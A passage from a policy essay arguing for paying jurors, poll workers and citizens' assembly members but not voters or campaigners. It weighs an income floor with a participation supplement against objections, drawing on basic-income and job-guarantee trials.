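Governments should pay people who give up substantial time to a public duty. Jurors are the clearest case, because a court chooses them at random and orders them to come. Payment therefore cannot attract the wrong people, but low pay excludes those who cannot afford to miss work. Courts should pay every juror at least the local minimum wage for the day, cover child care and travel, and make up lost earnings up to a reasonable limit. Poll workers should also receive a wage, since election offices need people who turn up on time and follow the rules.

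Members of citizens' assemblies should be paid more than their expenses, because so few people accept an invitation. Full-time service programs such as AmeriCorps need to pay a living allowance, because people cannot do 1,700 hours of service and also hold a job. With an income floor, the allowance could be smaller, and poorer people could afford to join.

Voting should stay unpaid, even in elections where US law allows payment. In San Francisco, help with practical obstacles raised later turnout, but payment alone did not, so a government would do better to provide rides, time off and clear information. It should also not pay people to sign petitions, campaign, attend rallies, or write to their representatives. Officials learn what citizens want from these activities, and they could no longer trust what they learned if some people had been paid to take part. Paying for them would also let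 the government favor its supporters.

Paying people to take part in public decisions can turn into paying for opinions. An assembly member may worry that the organizers will not invite her again if she disagrees with them. Organizers should therefore choose members by lottery, pay everyone the same for attending, and commit to the full amount before the discussion starts. A ministry that wants a particular answer should not choose the members or handle the money.

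Volunteering raises a similar problem because many charities promote a cause. Officials could approve every registered nonprofit, whatever its views, and exclude only campaigning for or against candidates and laws. The rule would have to apply equally to all of them, so volunteers for a church and for a group that criticizes churches could claim hours spent serving meals, but not hours spent handing out campaign leaflets before a referendum. A separate body could confirm the hours and send the payment office only the total, so that the officials who control someone's income do not learn which group that person helps.

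Some citizens might then spend less time on politics because they would be paid for food bank work but not for campaigning. The cap of 30 hours a month would limit this, since people without jobs would still have most of their time free.

### The objection that the supplement brings back bureaucracy

People who favor an unconditional income argue that the supplement would bring back much of what they want to abolish. In their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner point out that neither a basic income nor a voluntary job guarantee requires officials to monitor people's behavior. Once an office exists to check hours, a later government could make the checks stricter or move money from the floor to the supplement. Supporters of an unconditional income also think the money would be better spent on payments without conditions. The floor and supplement in the example cost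 $845,000, enough to give each of the 1,000 people $845. The son who cares for his mother but fails the paperwork would then get $145 more.

The evidence from Arkansas, Nebraska and Georgia supports much of this objection. The floor limits the damage when officials wrongly refuse someone, though it does not prevent these mistakes. A person who loses $300 has a serious problem but can still buy food during an appeal. The floor also makes light checks feasible, which matters because most of the harm in these programs came from demands for proof.

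A government should be ready to drop the supplement. It could introduce it in randomly chosen areas, give people elsewhere an unconditional payment of the same average size, and compare how much care, study and volunteering the two groups do. If the supplement produced few additional hours, or hours that recipients of care did not want, the government should end it and add the money to the unconditional income floor.

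Atkinson's political argument also applies. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has permanently introduced a program that counts as a UBI. Voters who reject $845 for everyone might accept $700 for everyone plus extra for people who contribute. But nobody has tested this, and some of those voters would probably object to the $700 as well.

### The objection that a floor lets people withdraw

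People who believe everyone should contribute have the opposite worry, that some people guaranteed $700 will do nothing for anyone else and leave others to pay for them or care for their parents. They can cite the American trial of $1,000 a month, in which recipients spent most of their freed time on leisure, and the Malawian trial, in which a condition kept more girls in school. A floor would almost certainly lead to fewer approved hours than a strict condition, as it does in the invented example.

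Yet few people stop working completely. Growiec and colleagues conclude from a survey of the research that basic income generally did only limited harm to labor supply in experiments. Recipients in the German trial were as likely to have a job as the control group, although some moved to part-time work. Kasy and Lehner calculate that this shift cost the state about 90 euros a month per recipient in lost taxes and contributions, or 7.5% of the payment. Recipients also reported better mental health and a greater sense of purpose, gave more money to others and spent more time with friends. Some of the improvement in well-being lasted after the payments stopped.

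American recipients saw no such lasting gain in well-being. Kasy and Lehner think the difference may come from how generous and predictable the payments were, since people need both to change their lives. But both trials paid for three years, so length cannot explain the difference. The German recipients were also single people with middle incomes, who may cope better with freedom than people who have been out of work for years.

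For people who have been out of work for a long time, the best evidence comes from the Austrian town that guaranteed them jobs, which nearly all of them accepted. Kasy and Lehner report that the program raised total employment by about 555 days for each eligible person, with some of the increase coming from ordinary jobs and self-employment. People also moved out of short-term unemployment faster than in comparable towns, which suggests that they did not wait for a guaranteed job. The refugees who were willing to work without pay are further evidence that most people do not need a threat to do something worthwhile.

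Threatening to cut people's benefits has a mixed record even at getting them into ordinary jobs, as the American work requirements showed. A strict condition might do better with volunteering, because anyone can volunteer without an employer having to hire them. But the additional hours would come from people who do not want to be there, and someone who visits an old man only to keep their own income may be poor company.

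No experiment has shown what a permanent floor would do over a generation. Recipients in a three-year trial know they will need a job when the payments end, so they have a reason to keep working and maintain their skills. Children who grow up expecting a guaranteed income might not have that reason. If many people stopped working while others still had to do hard and necessary work, the government could raise the supplement for that work before it considered cutting the floor. If machines did most of the necessary work, the people who stopped working would be much less of a burden on everyone else.
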